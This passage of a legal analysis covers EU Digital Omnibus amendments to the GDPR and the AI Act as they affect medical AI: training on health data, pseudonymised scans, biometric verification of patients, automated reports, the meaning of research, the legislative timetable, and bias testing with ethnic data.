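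The privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called the result a "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the law would simply assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for data they entered decades ago, and that the safeguards in Article 88bis merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the text as keeping the weighing of interests, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), and notes that companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, though with less certainty. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the negotiations, said the agreement kept "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

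Article 88bis would supply only a legal basis under Article 6, so even if noyb is right about the presumption, a company would still need an Article 9 exception to train on medical records.

Article 88bis could matter in two smaller ways. First, a company that applies for records under the Health Data Space has to show a legal basis, which would be easier if a rule recognised AI development as a legitimate interest. Second, patients could gain a broader right to object. According to Cornelißen, the right to object in Article 21 would apply to any processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. At present, a patient at a private clinic cannot object to software reading her mammogram if the clinic relies on its contract with her. She could under Cornelißen's reading, but not if noyb is right that the reference to the right to object adds nothing. The negotiators should state which they mean.

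### Scans under a code

The Commission also wanted to amend the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. This resembles the Court of Justice's decision in *EDPS v SRB*, but the data protection authorities opposed the change. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that they thought a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not. They also objected to letting the Commission decide, by implementing act, when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

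The member states did not change the definition of personal data and instead wrote a separate Article 25a on pseudonymisation. Cornelißen explains that, under this article, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. They become personal again if that party passes them to someone who can. A company that processes data on another's behalf always remains subject to the GDPR. The EDPB is to explain how to pseudonymise data well in practice.

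That last rule would settle a question *EDPS v SRB* left open for hospitals. A supplier that analyses coded scans on a hospital's instructions would need an Article 28 contract even if it could not identify any patients, but one that receives the same scans for its own product could fall outside the GDPR. The supplier with the more self-interested purpose would then have fewer duties, which is awkward. The hospital's own duties would limit the damage, because it can still identify its patients and therefore still needs an Article 9 exception before it gives the scans away.

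A developer with a Health Data Space permit would gain little by claiming that its data are not personal, because the Health Data Space rules treat it as a controller and bind it to the permit either way. It could argue that it works with coded scans, has no key and may not try to identify anyone. The Commission's draft recital named the Health Data Space's ban on identifying people as the kind of legal obstacle that makes identification unlikely.

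### Checking that a patient is who she claims to be

Point (l) concerns biometric verification, the one-to-one check of a claimed identity. In the Council's May text, either the biometric data or the means of using them must be under the person's "sole control". Under the recitals, for example, the template may be on the person's own device, or the controller may store it encrypted with a key that only the person holds. Controllers should also prefer methods without biometrics where possible, according to the recitals, and member states may add safeguards.

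A radiotherapy department could meet this test by storing each patient's fingerprint template on a card that she keeps, and checking her finger against the card before every session. The fingerprint reader must not keep a copy. The department would no longer have to argue that fingerprints are necessary for treatment under the care exception, but it would still have to show that they are necessary to confirm her identity.

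The facial recognition system in Ceuta and Melilla would not qualify under point (l), because the health service there stores patients' templates with their medical records and can use them without the patient doing anything. Point (l) would also not cover an emergency department trying to identify an unconscious patient, since that means searching a whole database.

### Automated decisions and research

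The Omnibus also touches two other rules on which medical AI depends.

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone, such as an X-ray report that no radiologist has checked. The Commission wanted to reword it from a right not to be subject to such decisions into a list of cases in which they are allowed. It also wanted to make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council's first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, dropped the rewording, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The May text returns to Article 22 and keeps the right, but a recital repeats the Commission's point about contracts and adds that a controller must choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

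A private clinic could use that recital to argue that its contract with a patient allows an automated report. That argument would not be enough, because the May text keeps the rule that automated decisions may not rest on special categories of data without explicit consent or a law on grounds of substantial public interest. A hospital that wants ChestLink to report alone would be in the same position as today.

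The change to "scientific research" would matter more, because each member state can currently define the term itself. The Commission proposed a broad definition that included technological development and allowed a commercial aim. The February draft removed that definition, and the May draft added a stricter one. Research would have to be autonomous and independent, follow the methods and ethical standards of its field, aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and produce verifiable and transparent results. The recitals allow commercial motives and some secrecy to protect intellectual property, but a controller could not qualify just by describing its work as research.

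Applied to training, the definition would favour a hospital that publishes how its model performs, including where it fails. A company that did the same could also qualify, but one that wanted to keep its error rates confidential would have a weak claim. Cegedim Santé, the French software supplier that called its database of patient histories public-interest research, would have had to show independence and published results, and could not have relied much on the label in the doctors' contracts.

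Two further amendments in the May text would help researchers who reuse records. The first would treat further processing for research as compatible with the original purpose without a separate test, if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. The second would let a hospital that cannot reach thousands of former patients inform them through a public notice instead of individually, which the GDPR now allows only for those who received the data from someone else. Researchers relying on the research exception in Article 9 would still need a basis in EU or national law.

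### The timetable

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exception in Article 9 | Development and operation of AI, with a duty to avoid and remove sensitive data | Incidental and residual data only | Incidental and residual data only |
| Legitimate interest for AI | New Article 88c | Recital only | Article 88bis |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |

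In June, the member states' ambassadors removed the file from the agenda and left it to the incoming Irish presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. When the member states adopted their position in October, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Rudl and Cornelißen report that Germany objected to the rules on cookies and trade secrets and to the lack of an impact assessment. That may be why noyb could list Germany among the supporters of the AI clause despite its vote.

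The European Parliament has yet to adopt its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Two of its committees have worked on a draft report, but the political groups were still far apart on 6 October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission start only after Parliament adopts its position, and they can change any part of the text. A hospital planning a project for 2027 should therefore assume that Article 9 will still have its ten exceptions.

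### Checking a model for bias

The reform of the AI Act, by contrast, is already law. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, extends this permission beyond high-risk systems and to those who use a system as well as those who build it. It relies on the exception for substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR.

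Hospitals had lacked such a rule, which left the Norwegian developers of the heart-failure model with no easy way to test it for ethnic bias. An EU hospital in that position may now process ethnic origin for the purpose, on conditions that include the following:

- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The hospital pseudonymises the data, secures them and limits who can open them.
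- It does not pass them to anyone else.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias.
- It records why the processing was strictly necessary.

The ban on sharing data will cause trouble when a hospital finds a bias that the supplier has to correct. The hospital can tell the supplier that the model misses twice as many cases in one group, but it cannot send the list of patients with their ethnicity. The supplier will then need to find comparable data of its own.

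Even under the rule, a hospital that has not recorded its patients' ethnicity would have to ask them, and those who distrust the question may decline to answer.

It also does not cover ethnicity as an ordinary input. Some older formulas for kidney function adjusted the result according to whether the patient was Black. A program that does this uses ethnic origin to diagnose, so the hospital must justify that use under the care exception and show that the adjustment is necessary for an accurate result.
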